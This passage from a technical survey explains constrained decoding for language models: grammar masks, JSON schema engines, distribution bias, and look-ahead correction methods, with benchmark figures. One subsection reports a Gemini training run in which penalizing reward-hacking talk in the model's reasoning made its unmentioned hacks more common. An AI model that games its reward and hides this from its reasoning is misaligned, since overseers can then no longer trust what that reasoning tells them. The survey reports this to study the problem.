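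They illustrate the problem with a model whose most likely next words are "great" and "huge", neither of which the grammar allows. The model has to choose among less likely tokens and picks "real". Every step is valid under the grammar, but that early choice leads to "real disaster" when the correct answer was "major success".

For each training input, the program generates three masked samples and adds a fourth candidate from beam search, a procedure that follows several partial outputs at once and keeps the most probable. A frozen copy of the base model scores each candidate in two ways, so no one has to supply correct answers. The direct reward is the average log-probability per token of the output given the input. The reverse reward is the average log-probability of the input given the output, which is higher when the output preserves more of the input's content. Training makes a candidate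 more likely if its combined reward exceeds the average of the other three.

The mask applies only to generation. All scoring uses unmasked probabilities, because masking hides how unlikely a token was. If the grammar allows only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, the mask rescales the first to 0.67, which makes a very unlikely token look likely.

Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models of three sizes on translating English into sign-language glosses (written labels for signs), sorting scientific abstracts into a hierarchy of fields, and finding names in text. Every method used the grammar mask. "Greedy" means taking the most probable allowed token at each step. The scores below are out of 100.

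| Task | Model size | Base model, greedy | Base model, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| | 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| | 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| | 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

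GrammarRL beat greedy decoding of the base model in all nine comparisons, by 9.8 points on average, and required no extra computation during generation. On names, however, beam search with the base model beat GrammarRL at every size. Each configuration had only one training run, so the results do not show how much a second run would differ. A new grammar also requires a new training run.

These scores measure how well the model did the task, not its distance from g. The rewards are designed to favor some valid outputs over others, so GrammarRL can't be expected to preserve the base model's ratios.

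Training on either reward alone could make the model worse. With only the reverse reward, the 8B model's score on names fell from 75.2 to 59.7, although every output still obeyed the grammar. The model had learned to satisfy the reward in a way that did not help with the task.

### When training hides violations from the checker

Training raises the probability of whatever the checker approves, which can include violations it misses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case of this at Google, where a training run mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. Reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task.

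Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of reward hacking in the finished solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement.

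If the 26% increase reflects the actual number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

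The same effect can undermine a filter that uses the checker the model trained against. The imperfect filter from the previous section missed 5% of violations, and 1.3% of the outputs it released broke the constraint when 20% of raw outputs did. If training cuts violations to 5% of raw outputs but the filter then misses 60% of them, the share of violations among released outputs rises to 3.1%.

How much this matters depends on the constraint and the training objective. A search for the string "amazing" makes no mistakes, so GUARD can safely use it for both training and filtering. The classifier that judges story endings can make mistakes, so g will include some stories that it wrongly accepts. But DPG trains the model to match g, so its objective doesn't reward making those stories more common than they are in g. Training that only maximizes the classifier's score has no such limit, and will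 favor endings that the classifier wrongly accepts if those are the easiest to learn.

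## Blocking invalid tokens in left-to-right models

Token masking prevents an autoregressive model from choosing any token that would make the output invalid. Filtering discards invalid outputs after the model has finished them, and retraining only makes them rarer. Masking alone does not change the model's weights, but GrammarRL combined it with training.

Developers mostly use masking to enforce formats. Software that calls a language model often needs the reply in JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. A JSON Schema specifies the required fields, the type of each value and other limits. Masking also works for database queries and program code.

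### How a mask works

Suppose a schema requires an "age" field that holds a whole number, and the model has written `{"age": ` so far. For simplicity, assume only four tokens have any probability.

| Next token | Model's probability | Valid? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.70 | no | 0 |
| `4` | 0.20 | yes | 0.80 |
| `3` | 0.05 | yes | 0.20 |
| `un` | 0.05 | no | 0 |

The quotation mark would begin a string such as "42", which is a common mistake. Each step of generation goes as follows:

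1. A parser, a program that checks text against a formal grammar, reads the latest token and updates its record of what can come next.
2. The program finds every token after which some continuation would complete a valid text.
3. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a probability of zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, here 0.25, so that they add up to 1.
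5. It draws a token and appends it.

The token that ends the text is valid only when the text is already complete.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the set of valid tokens after a text x as

c(x) = { v in the vocabulary : there is a text y such that x followed by v and y fits the grammar }.

If m(x) is the total probability of the tokens in c(x), masking draws each valid token v with probability p(v | x) / m(x).

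### When tokens and grammar symbols do not match

Normally, a program called a lexer first groups characters into terminals, such as numbers, names and brackets, and a parser then checks the order of the terminals. A language model's tokens come from the statistics of its training text, so their boundaries often differ from those of the terminals. One token may hold a fragment of a terminal or several terminals. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) call this token misalignment the main source of complexity in masking software.

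*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a terminal that spans several tokens. The grammar has three operators, `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`, and the model has written `b` and then `v`. The parser has not advanced because it has not received a complete operator. The lexer's state shows that only these three operators remain possible, so `a`, `l` and `o` are valid next tokens and `x` is invalid.

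In an example from Park and colleagues, one token spans two terminals. Terminal B is an *a* followed by one or more *b*s, terminal C is an *a* followed by one or more *c*s, and a valid text alternates between them, starting with B. The model's vocabulary is `a`, `b`, `c`, `ab`, `ac` and `aba`. The token `aba` is valid at the start because it contains a complete B and an *a* that can still become the required C. After `aba`, the mask leaves only `c`, because `b` would produce a second B where a C is required, and the lexer cannot continue with any token that starts with another *a*.

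Checking every token at every step is slow, since Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 about 262,000. Park and colleagues compute a table beforehand that lists the sequences of terminals that could result from each combination of lexer state and model token. During generation, the program compares these sequences with what the parser can accept.

Engines also use shortcuts, such as ruling out every longer token that begins with an impossible shorter one. For each parser state, an engine can sort the vocabulary in advance into tokens that are always valid, tokens that are never valid, and tokens whose validity depends on the earlier text. A token made of two closing brackets belongs to the last group because it is valid only if two brackets are open. During generation, the parser checks only that group. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*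 also works out in advance when the tokens in that group are valid, and computes masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods on programming-language grammars.

AI agents are harder to constrain because a single request may offer the model dozens or hundreds of external tools, each with its own format. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine for this case, and vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models, include it. The engine leaves ordinary text unconstrained. When the model writes a tag that opens a tool call, the engine applies the grammar for that tool's arguments until the call ends. To save time, it reuses masks that different tools share and can postpone building a mask until generation reaches the state that needs it. The engine guarantees the form of each call, but not that the model calls the right tool.

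### The guarantee and its conditions

Masking guarantees that any text that ends normally is valid. The empty text can be extended into a valid one, the mask allows only tokens that keep this possible, and the model can stop only when the text is complete. The model also always has an allowed choice, provided that its vocabulary includes every character as a token.

This argument depends on a checker that is exact on prefixes (unfinished texts). If the checker passes a token it should block, the output may be invalid or reach a point where no valid token exists. If it blocks too much, it causes no violations, but the model can't produce some acceptable outputs. Both errors occur in real software. According to the parser-stack paper, the tool Syncode saves time by checking only the first two terminals in each token, but this lets some invalid tokens through. Park and colleagues found existing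 tools that blocked valid tokens or never finished preparing a simple grammar.

For some constraints, nobody has an efficient exact checker. In Kim and colleagues' puzzle example from the previous section, the checker would have to determine whether a puzzle has a solution before the model finishes writing it. The rule that a text must contain "amazing" is easy to check, but a mask has nothing to block until the last position, so it behaves like the crude sampler that Kim and colleagues used for comparison. A toxicity threshold has both problems, because few openings guarantee a violation and no parser can identify them.

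The second condition is that generation finishes before the length limit. A mask ensures that a valid ending exists, but not that the model reaches it. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes such a failure in JSON mode, an older feature that enforces valid JSON but not a particular schema. If the prompt does not ask for JSON, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the limit. JSON allows spaces between its symbols, so each space is a valid token, but the truncated text is not valid JSON.

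Finally, the engine must support every feature of the specification. If a schema requires a number to be at least 100 and the engine ignores minimums, the mask guarantees that the output is a number but not that it is at least 100.

### How masking changes the distribution

Even an exact mask generally does not sample from the constrained target g. Özgü and colleagues show this with five-bit strings, where the 17 valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. A model that chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability for each bit gives each of the 32 possible strings probability 1/32, so g gives each valid string probability 1/17.

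At the first step of masked generation, 0 and 1 are both valid, and each has probability 1/2. If the model draws 0, the mask forces the other four bits to be 0. The string 00000 comes up half the time, 8.5 times as often as it should. Each of the other 16 strings has probability 1/32, a little over half of what it should be.

The mask allows any token that has a valid continuation, however unlikely the model is to write one. The unmasked model would produce a valid string one time in 16 after an initial 0 and every time after an initial 1. A sampler that weighted the two choices by these probabilities would pick 0 with probability 1/17.

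The same calculation works for any grammar. Let m₁, …, mₙ be the total probability of the valid tokens at each step of a valid text x. Masking divides by each of these numbers in turn, so

q(x) = p(x) / (m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ), while g(x) = p(x) / Z.

Masking therefore produces x too often by a factor of Z / (m₁ · … · mₙ). For 00000, the product is 1/16 and Z is 17/32, which gives 8.5. Masking makes a text too common when it removes a lot of probability while generating it, which means the model was unlikely to write that text. If the product is the same for every valid text, masking samples from g exactly. This happens when the only rule is a fixed opening phrase.

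In the five-bit example, the distortion is 0.75 nats measured as KL(q‖g) and 0.47 nats as KL(g‖q). The error in the probability of the all-zero string grows quickly with length. With 20 bits, masking still gives that string probability 1/2, but its target probability is 1/524,289.

A similar effect could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe a hypothetical model about to answer "89,000" where the format allows only digits. The mask blocks the comma, which forces the model into an unfamiliar continuation, and it might produce 890000 instead. Methods that estimate how likely each choice is to lead to a valid output can reduce the distortion, but they require more computation.

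### What happens without enforcement

Many developers put the schema in the prompt, check the reply and retry if it fails. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, October 2026) measured how often this goes wrong for nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The study ran questions through a three-step pipeline with a separate schema for each step. After a failure, the program sent the model the error message and allowed up to three more attempts.

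Of 3,997 attempts, 28.2% failed. The failure rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures. Without Haiku, the rate was 9.3%. Retrying fixed most failures, and 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps.

In the most common failure, which occurred 681 times, the model wrapped its JSON in Markdown code fences, which a strict parser rejects. When Verma removed the fences, only 48% of these replies passed. Most of the others had a field that was too long, a problem the error message sent back to the model had not mentioned. All 24 of Haiku's incomplete runs ended with a length violation.

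A mask could prevent wrapped replies and, in an engine that supports length limits, overlong fields. It would help less with the identifier `888_7th_avenue`, which GPT-5.6 produced even though the schema required identifiers to start with a letter. A mask would force a letter, but the task did not specify which valid identifier to use instead. Verma's schemas also had rules that compare fields, such as requiring a stated count to match the length of a list. These rules were written in Python and have no equivalent in JSON Schema, so a program has to check them after generation.

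### Valid replies with wrong content

In September 2026, Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks each, with and without masks (*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*). The tasks included reading a receipt and calling a function. The content score, from 0 to 1, measures whether the values match the expected ones or, for function calls, whether the right functions and parameters are present.

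| Model | Valid, no mask | Valid, mask | Content score, no mask | Content score, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The masked columns show results for XGrammar, the predecessor of XGrammar-2. Outlines, another engine, also reached 100% validity for every model. With only 14 tasks per model, the total improvement in validity is eight outputs out of 70.

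Masking eliminated type errors. On the receipt task without masking, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", and scored zero. The mask forced them to write numbers, and those numbers were correct.

Masking could not supply a missing step. One task asked for a web search followed by an email, and Qwen3-0.6B called only the search function, with or without a mask. The schema required at least one call, so the reply was valid. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and received a full score, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The score measures only whether a parameter is present, not whether its content makes sense, so the values in the last column of the table are somewhat too high.

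Studies disagree on whether masking makes answers better or worse. Geng and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three reasoning tasks and found equal or slightly higher accuracy with every engine. On school-level mathematics problems, for example, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. According to the summary in *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, all outputs were valid with masking but answer accuracy fell. *The Constraint Tax* treats the model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validation software as a single system, which may explain why results from one setup do not carry over to another. It recommends separately reporting validity, accuracy and the share of answers that are valid but wrong.

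Masking often adds little time. In Chavan's test, XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds per schema on average and up to 19.5 seconds for the most complex one. Masking can also save time. The Guidance engine skips the model wherever the grammar allows only one continuation, which cut the time per token from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds in Geng and colleagues' function-call test.

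### Schemas that engines do not support

Chavan wrote the 14 schemas for the test, and both engines could handle all of them. Schemas used in practice can be much harder. In January 2025, Geng and colleagues tested six engines on about 10,000 real schemas. They measured the share of schemas each engine accepts and the share for which it also produces a valid output. Their compliance rate is the second share divided by the first. The table shows results for two of their collections, one of function-call formats and one of difficult schemas from GitHub.

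| | Function calls: accepted | Valid output | Compliance | Hard schemas: accepted | Valid output | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 98% | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 93% | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 100% | 9% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's perfect compliance on the hard schemas covers only the 9% that its service accepted. Similarly, the filter in the second section has zero violations but leaves many requests unanswered. The open-source engines accepted far more schemas and failed more often on them. Some of those failures were timeouts, with limits of 40 seconds for preparing the grammar and another 40 for generation. OpenAI's figures also come from a different model, so its valid-output rates are hard to compare with the others.

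A valid output does not show that the engine enforced the schema, because a model can follow a rule that the mask leaves out, and the test produced only one output per schema. Geng and colleagues therefore tested the engines directly, using an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features. XGrammar failed to prepare a schema in 3 categories but let at least one invalid example through in 38. Guidance failed to prepare a schema in 25 and let an invalid example through in 1. A developer would notice immediately if an engine failed to prepare a schema, but would not notice an unenforced rule until the model broke it. These figures describe versions that are almost two years old.

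In February 2026, *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues) tested the commercial services on a harder task. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had to extract data from 35 PDF documents into JSON, under five schemas with 12 to 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 replies were valid, but only 77 were valid with the providers' structured-output modes, which use masking.

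Most of the drop came from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected. With the prompt alone, it had produced 26 valid replies out of 42. The total for the other four schemas changed little, from 81 valid replies without masking to 77 with it, but results for individual models changed a great deal. On research papers, GPT-5.2 rose from 6% of fields correct to 51%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 49% to zero.

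No model produced a valid reply in either mode for the 369-field schema, which covers company financial reports. A complete answer was about 24,000 tokens long. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that the compiled grammar may have exceeded the providers' internal limits, or that having to fill in every required field may have made replies exceed the length limit. They did not test which is right. Neither explanation would contradict the guarantee, which covers only schemas that the engine accepts and replies that the model finishes.

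### What model providers promise

OpenAI states that with its feature the model "will always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema", but the same document then lists exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* also promises "always valid" output, but later says the feature guarantees compliance "in most cases".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses for safety reasons | Reply may not follow the schema; a separate field marks the refusal | Reply may not follow the schema; the stop reason is "refusal" |
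| Reply reaches the length limit | May be incomplete | May be incomplete; the stop reason shows it |
| Value from a fixed list | No exception listed | Capitalization may differ, with no warning |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Supported, except in fine-tuned models | Not supported |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Supported | Not supported |

A program can detect the first two exceptions from the information that comes with the reply. The capitalization exception is harder to notice because the reply ends normally with no error. For example, if the schema allows "Conversation topic 3", Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3". A strict checker would count this as a violation. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when they compare such values.

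OpenAI also warns that structured replies can contain mistakes, and that the model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. If the schema requires a person's name, for example, the model can't omit it when the text doesn't mention one. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt what to return in such cases.

Both companies reject schemas with unsupported features, and so does Amazon's Bedrock service. Bedrock may take a few minutes to compile a new grammar, according to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*. Anthropic also limits a request to 24 optional parameters and stops compiling after 180 seconds.

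Most of Anthropic's programming libraries avoid such rejections by changing the schema before they send it. If a field must be a whole number of at least 100, the library sends a schema that allows any whole number and puts the minimum in the field's description, where the model can read it. Some of the library functions then check the reply against the original schema. The mask therefore guarantees a whole number, but the minimum depends on the description, which works as a prompt, and on the check, if there is one, which works as a filter.

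## Estimating whether a partial text can still satisfy the constraint

A token mask checks only whether a partial text has a valid ending. Sampling from the constrained target g also requires the look-ahead factor h(u), the probability that the base model, continuing from the partial text u, finishes with a text that meets the constraint. For the empty text, h(u) equals the acceptance rate Z. For a finished text x, it equals b(x), which is 1 if x meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't.

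### The exact correction

Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next token a, on the condition that the finished text will meet the constraint:

g(a | u) = p(a | u) · h(ua) / h(u),

where ua is u followed by a. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the program only has to multiply each token's probability by its look-ahead factor and rescale the results to add up to 1. Over a whole text, each numerator h cancels the next denominator. What remains is p(x) · b(x) / Z, which is g(x).

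In the five-bit example from the previous section, the valid strings are 00000 and every string that starts with 1. The look-ahead factor is 1/16 if the first bit is 0 and 1 if the first bit is 1.

| First bit | Model's probability | Look-ahead factor | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 16/17 |

The products sum to 17/32, which is Z. Masking is equivalent to rounding every positive look-ahead factor up to 1, which leaves the options for the first choice equally likely.

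Computing h exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid endings. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 30 tokens still to write, there are about 10¹⁵³ possible endings. There is no general shortcut for a neural language model, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it. The program would also have to compute h separately for every candidate token at every step. If it could compute h efficiently for every constraint, it could sample from g one token at a time, which Kim and colleagues' theorem rules out unless P equals NP.

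Practical methods therefore estimate h. If the program applies the estimate on top of an exact mask, a wrong positive value distorts the distribution but cannot cause a violation. If the estimate replaces the mask, overrating a bad token can produce an invalid text. An estimate of zero for a token that has valid endings makes those endings impossible to generate. CARS, the adaptive filter from the second section, stores an upper bound p_u on h(u), so its estimate is never too low. The bound tightens with each draw, and the final check removes any invalid text that the bound lets through.

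### Early learned predictors

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduces PPLM, a method that steers a language model with a small attribute model, which can be a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier. Before generating each token, PPLM computes how to change the language model's stored representation of the earlier text to raise the attribute score. It shifts the representation in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times, and then computes new next-token probabilities. Large shifts produce unrealistic text, so PPLM also penalizes distance from the original probabilities and blends them with the new ones. PPLM makes the attribute more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because nothing in the procedure sets a violating token's probability to zero.

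*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to estimate the look-ahead factor, the probability that a partial text will have the desired attribute once finished. The training data consists of every possible opening of each text, labeled by whether the full text has the attribute. During generation, the program multiplies the probability of each of the model's 200 most likely next tokens by the classifier's estimate for the text with that token added, then rescales the results to sum to one.

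In one test, FUDGE had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a ten-syllable line that fitted the metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. After seven syllables of a line that had to rhyme with "fear", it wrote "pretty clear" instead of just "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable. It met all three conditions for 44% of 154 opening lines, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for PPLM or the base model. The rule-based checker passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines.

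Yang and Klein state that FUDGE cannot guarantee the attribute, because its classifier is approximate and the program considers only 200 tokens. If the classifier overrates a token, the text can end up violating the constraint. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) reports a keyword-writing test in which FUDGE's outputs satisfied the constraint only 47% of the time.

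### Weighted particles

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distribution by comparing several partial texts, called particles, as the program writes them. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) proposed it as an alternative to standard decoding. In the version that Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe, generation with a mask works as follows:

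1. Each particle draws its next token from the masked distribution.
2. The program multiplies the particle's weight by m, the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed.
3. When the weights become too unequal, the program draws a new set of particles from the old set in proportion to weight. It copies promising texts and drops others.
4. At the end, it picks one finished text at random, again in proportion to weight.

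The weights cancel out masking's division by m at each step. In the five-bit example, a particle with the string 00000 has a final weight of 1/16, while any other valid string has a weight of 1. The table shows how often the program would return 00000 if it weighted finished strings and skipped the resampling in step 3.

| Particles | Chance of returning 00000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 27.9% |
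| 4 | 12.9% |
| 16 | 6.6% |
| Target g | 5.9% |

A single particle gets no correction, because there are no other particles to compare it with. More particles bring the result closer to g, but any finite number leaves some error.

Resampling saves computation by abandoning dead ends early. Lipkin and colleagues give an example in which no word may exceed five characters. A model that has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" hasn't broken the rule yet, but the most likely continuation completes "mortgage", so almost none of the model's probability lies on tokens that the rule allows. The value of m drops sharply, and resampling will probably replace this particle with a copy of a better one.

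The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every candidate token, such as executing a partial program on a test case, because the sampler runs them only once per particle. Loula and colleagues found that sequential Monte Carlo needed 5 to 10 times fewer particles than methods that apply the constraints only at the end.

A finished text that fails the checker gets weight zero, so the program never returns it as long as another particle passes. If all the particles fail or run out of space, the program has nothing valid to return. A poor estimate of a particle's prospects does not change the distribution that the method approaches in the limit, but the method needs more particles to get close to it. Parys and colleagues object that users have no principled way to tell when they have enough particles, and that early samples can be badly biased.

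### Getting the weight from a few checks

Computing the weight m normally requires checking every token in the vocabulary. That is practical for a grammar with precomputed masks, but not for an arbitrary checker. In April 2025, Lipkin and colleagues introduced adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which produces an exact draw from the masked distribution and an estimate of m after checking only a few tokens.

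The program draws a token from the unmasked model and checks it. If the token fails, the program removes it from the list and draws again until one passes. That token becomes the next token of the text. To estimate m, the program then repeats the search, without restoring the tokens it has removed, until a draw passes again. The estimate is

(1 − r) / (n + 1),

where r is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the number of rejections in both searches.

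In the "age" example from the previous section, the invalid quotation mark had probability 0.70 and the valid tokens together had probability 0.25. Suppose the program draws the quotation mark, rejects it, draws `4`, and then draws `4` again in the second search. Then r is 0.70 and n is 1, so the estimate is 0.15. This is too low, but the average estimate over all possible runs is exactly 0.25. Sequential Monte Carlo still approaches g when its weights are random estimates that are correct on average.

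On a pattern-matching task, the first search alone took 0.13 seconds per text, while checking the whole vocabulary took 6.91 seconds. This speedup of about 50 times applies to a general-purpose checker, and engines that compile grammars in advance are already much faster than that baseline.

The next table shows accuracy on four tasks. "Filter" draws ten unconstrained texts and discards the failures, and the last column uses the new method with five particles.

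| Task | Base model | Masked distribution, one text | Filter, ten texts | Five weighted particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Planning goals | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 52.8% |
| Pattern matching | 57.0% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 99.0% |

The particles helped most on planning goals, where the check on partial texts misses many dead ends. They did not help on pattern matching, where that check is exact. On database queries, their advantage over the filter was within the margin of error, and they took about twice as long.

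For JSON, the score is the share of documents that fit the schema, so nearly 10% still failed. Weighted particles make validity more likely here but do not guarantee it, because the parser detects only some schema violations before the document ends, and five particles are not always enough to find a valid document.

### A correction learned in advance

Particle methods repeat their work for every request. SHIM (Özgü et al., August 2026) instead learns an estimate of h once for each grammar and language model, then applies it on top of an ordinary mask.

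The training data are 1,000 texts that the base model writes without a mask. The program runs each text through the parser and records the parser's state, the lexer's state and the token at every position. Every position in a text is labeled 1 if the finished text was valid and 0 if not. A small neural network or a logistic regression is then trained to predict the label, in at most five minutes. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the prediction.

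Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM on 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, which describe operations on strings of bits. They compared it with masking and with ASAp, a method that uses its earlier errors to adjust its sampling as it runs.

| | Average KL(g‖q) | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

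SHIM's divergence is four to five times lower than masking's, and SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long. The logistic regression was faster than masking, probably because it avoids choices that force long endings. The researchers calculated the divergence only over valid texts that appeared among 1,000 samples from the base model, so the figures exclude any probability a method gives to other valid texts, including rare ones that masking may favor.

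SHIM can only reweight tokens that the mask allows, so it keeps the mask's guarantee even when its predictions are wrong. But wrong predictions can make the distribution worse than masking alone does. This happened on two of the 14 grammars with the logistic regression, on three with the neural network, and on one of four database queries, where the divergence rose from 0.251 to 0.375 with the logistic regression. SHIM gives the same estimate to all partial texts with the same parser state, lexer state and candidate token, even if the model is likely to finish one of them correctly and not another. Training also needs a mix of valid and invalid texts, and at an acceptance rate of 0.001, 1,000 samples would contain about one valid text.

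### Companion models that allow exact calculation

Zhang and colleagues' system, Ctrl-G, instead does the look-ahead calculation with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model trained to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a fixed set of hidden states and draws each token from probabilities attached to the current state. Once the current state is given, the rest of the text does not depend on what came before, so the program does not have to consider every possible history.

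The constraint must take the form of a finite automaton, a machine that reads one token at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts the text if it stops in an accepting state. Three states are enough for the rule that a text must contain "gets cold". The first means that no match is in progress, the second that the last word was "gets", and the third that the phrase has appeared.

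Let H_t(z, s) be the probability that the text will end in an accepting state, given hidden state z and automaton state s after t tokens. At the final position, H is 1 if s is accepting and 0 otherwise. The program then works backward:

H_t(z, s) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) · Σ_v P(v | z′) · H_{t+1}(z′, s after reading v).

The sums run over the next hidden state z′ and the next token v. A table of these values replaces the sum over 10¹⁵³ endings. To estimate h for a partial text, the program averages H over the hidden states, weighting each by its probability given the text so far.

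Even a companion model with one hidden state, which treats every token as an independent draw, shows why this helps. Suppose each token has a 1 in 13,000 chance of being "amazing". The probability that a 30-token text contains the word is then 0.0023, the rate Kim and colleagues measured. Suppose the language model has written "The view was" and gives "amazing" a 1% probability of being the next token, with 20 more to follow. The look-ahead factor is 1 for "amazing" and about 0.0015 for any other token, so the corrected probability of "amazing" is about 87%. A mask would leave it at 1% and usually force the word in at the end.

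Zhang and colleagues show the same contrast with sentences that must end in "in the park". A masking tool attached the phrase to unrelated text, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

Ctrl-G guarantees validity because its estimate is exactly zero whenever the automaton can no longer accept the text within the remaining tokens. On the keyword test, it satisfied the constraint in 100% of cases, compared with 47% for FUDGE. If the companion model approximates the language model poorly, the relative probabilities of valid texts are wrong, but the texts remain valid. A new constraint requires a new automaton but no new training. The main restriction is the need for a compact automaton. Nobody has one for a learned toxicity score, and even a formal grammar can require a huge number of states.

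*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to nondeterministic automata, which can be in several states at once and are often much smaller than deterministic ones. For the paper's database-query grammar, the nondeterministic automaton had about 32,000 states at the token level, while the attempt to build the deterministic one ran out of memory. The paper also uses the companion's estimates inside sequential Monte Carlo, whose weights correct the companion's errors as the number of particles grows.

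One of their methods tightens the mask without using the companion, blocking every token that cannot lead to a valid ending within the length limit. This fixes the truncation problem from the previous section. With a limit of 128 tokens, an ordinary mask with four particles produced valid JSON function calls 95.3% of the time, and the tighter mask did so 100% of the time. Generation was 1.10 times slower than unconstrained sampling with the tighter mask and 1.08 times slower with the ordinary one.

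Adding the companion made generation 3.1 to 10.2 times slower, depending on the companion's size. With one particle, nothing corrects the companion's errors, and accuracy on database queries was 56.2% with the companion and 59.0% with the tighter mask alone. With eight particles, accuracy on these queries was 69.1% with the companion, 69.0% with the tighter mask alone, and 67.2% with the ordinary mask.

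### A claim of almost-sure safety

Automata cannot practically express a requirement such as "harmless". *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless claims a guarantee for this kind of constraint. Its system, InferenceGuard, uses a learned cost model to score how harmful a response is, and counts the response as safe if its total cost stays within a budget d.

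InferenceGuard tracks the remaining budget in a number z, which the paper calls the safety state. It starts at d, and each token with cost c updates it:

new z = (z − c) / γ,

where γ is a discount factor of 0.999. Ignoring the discount, a budget of 10 falls to 3 after costs of 4 and 3, and a further cost of 5 takes it to −2. In the theory, a response whose budget runs out receives an infinite penalty.

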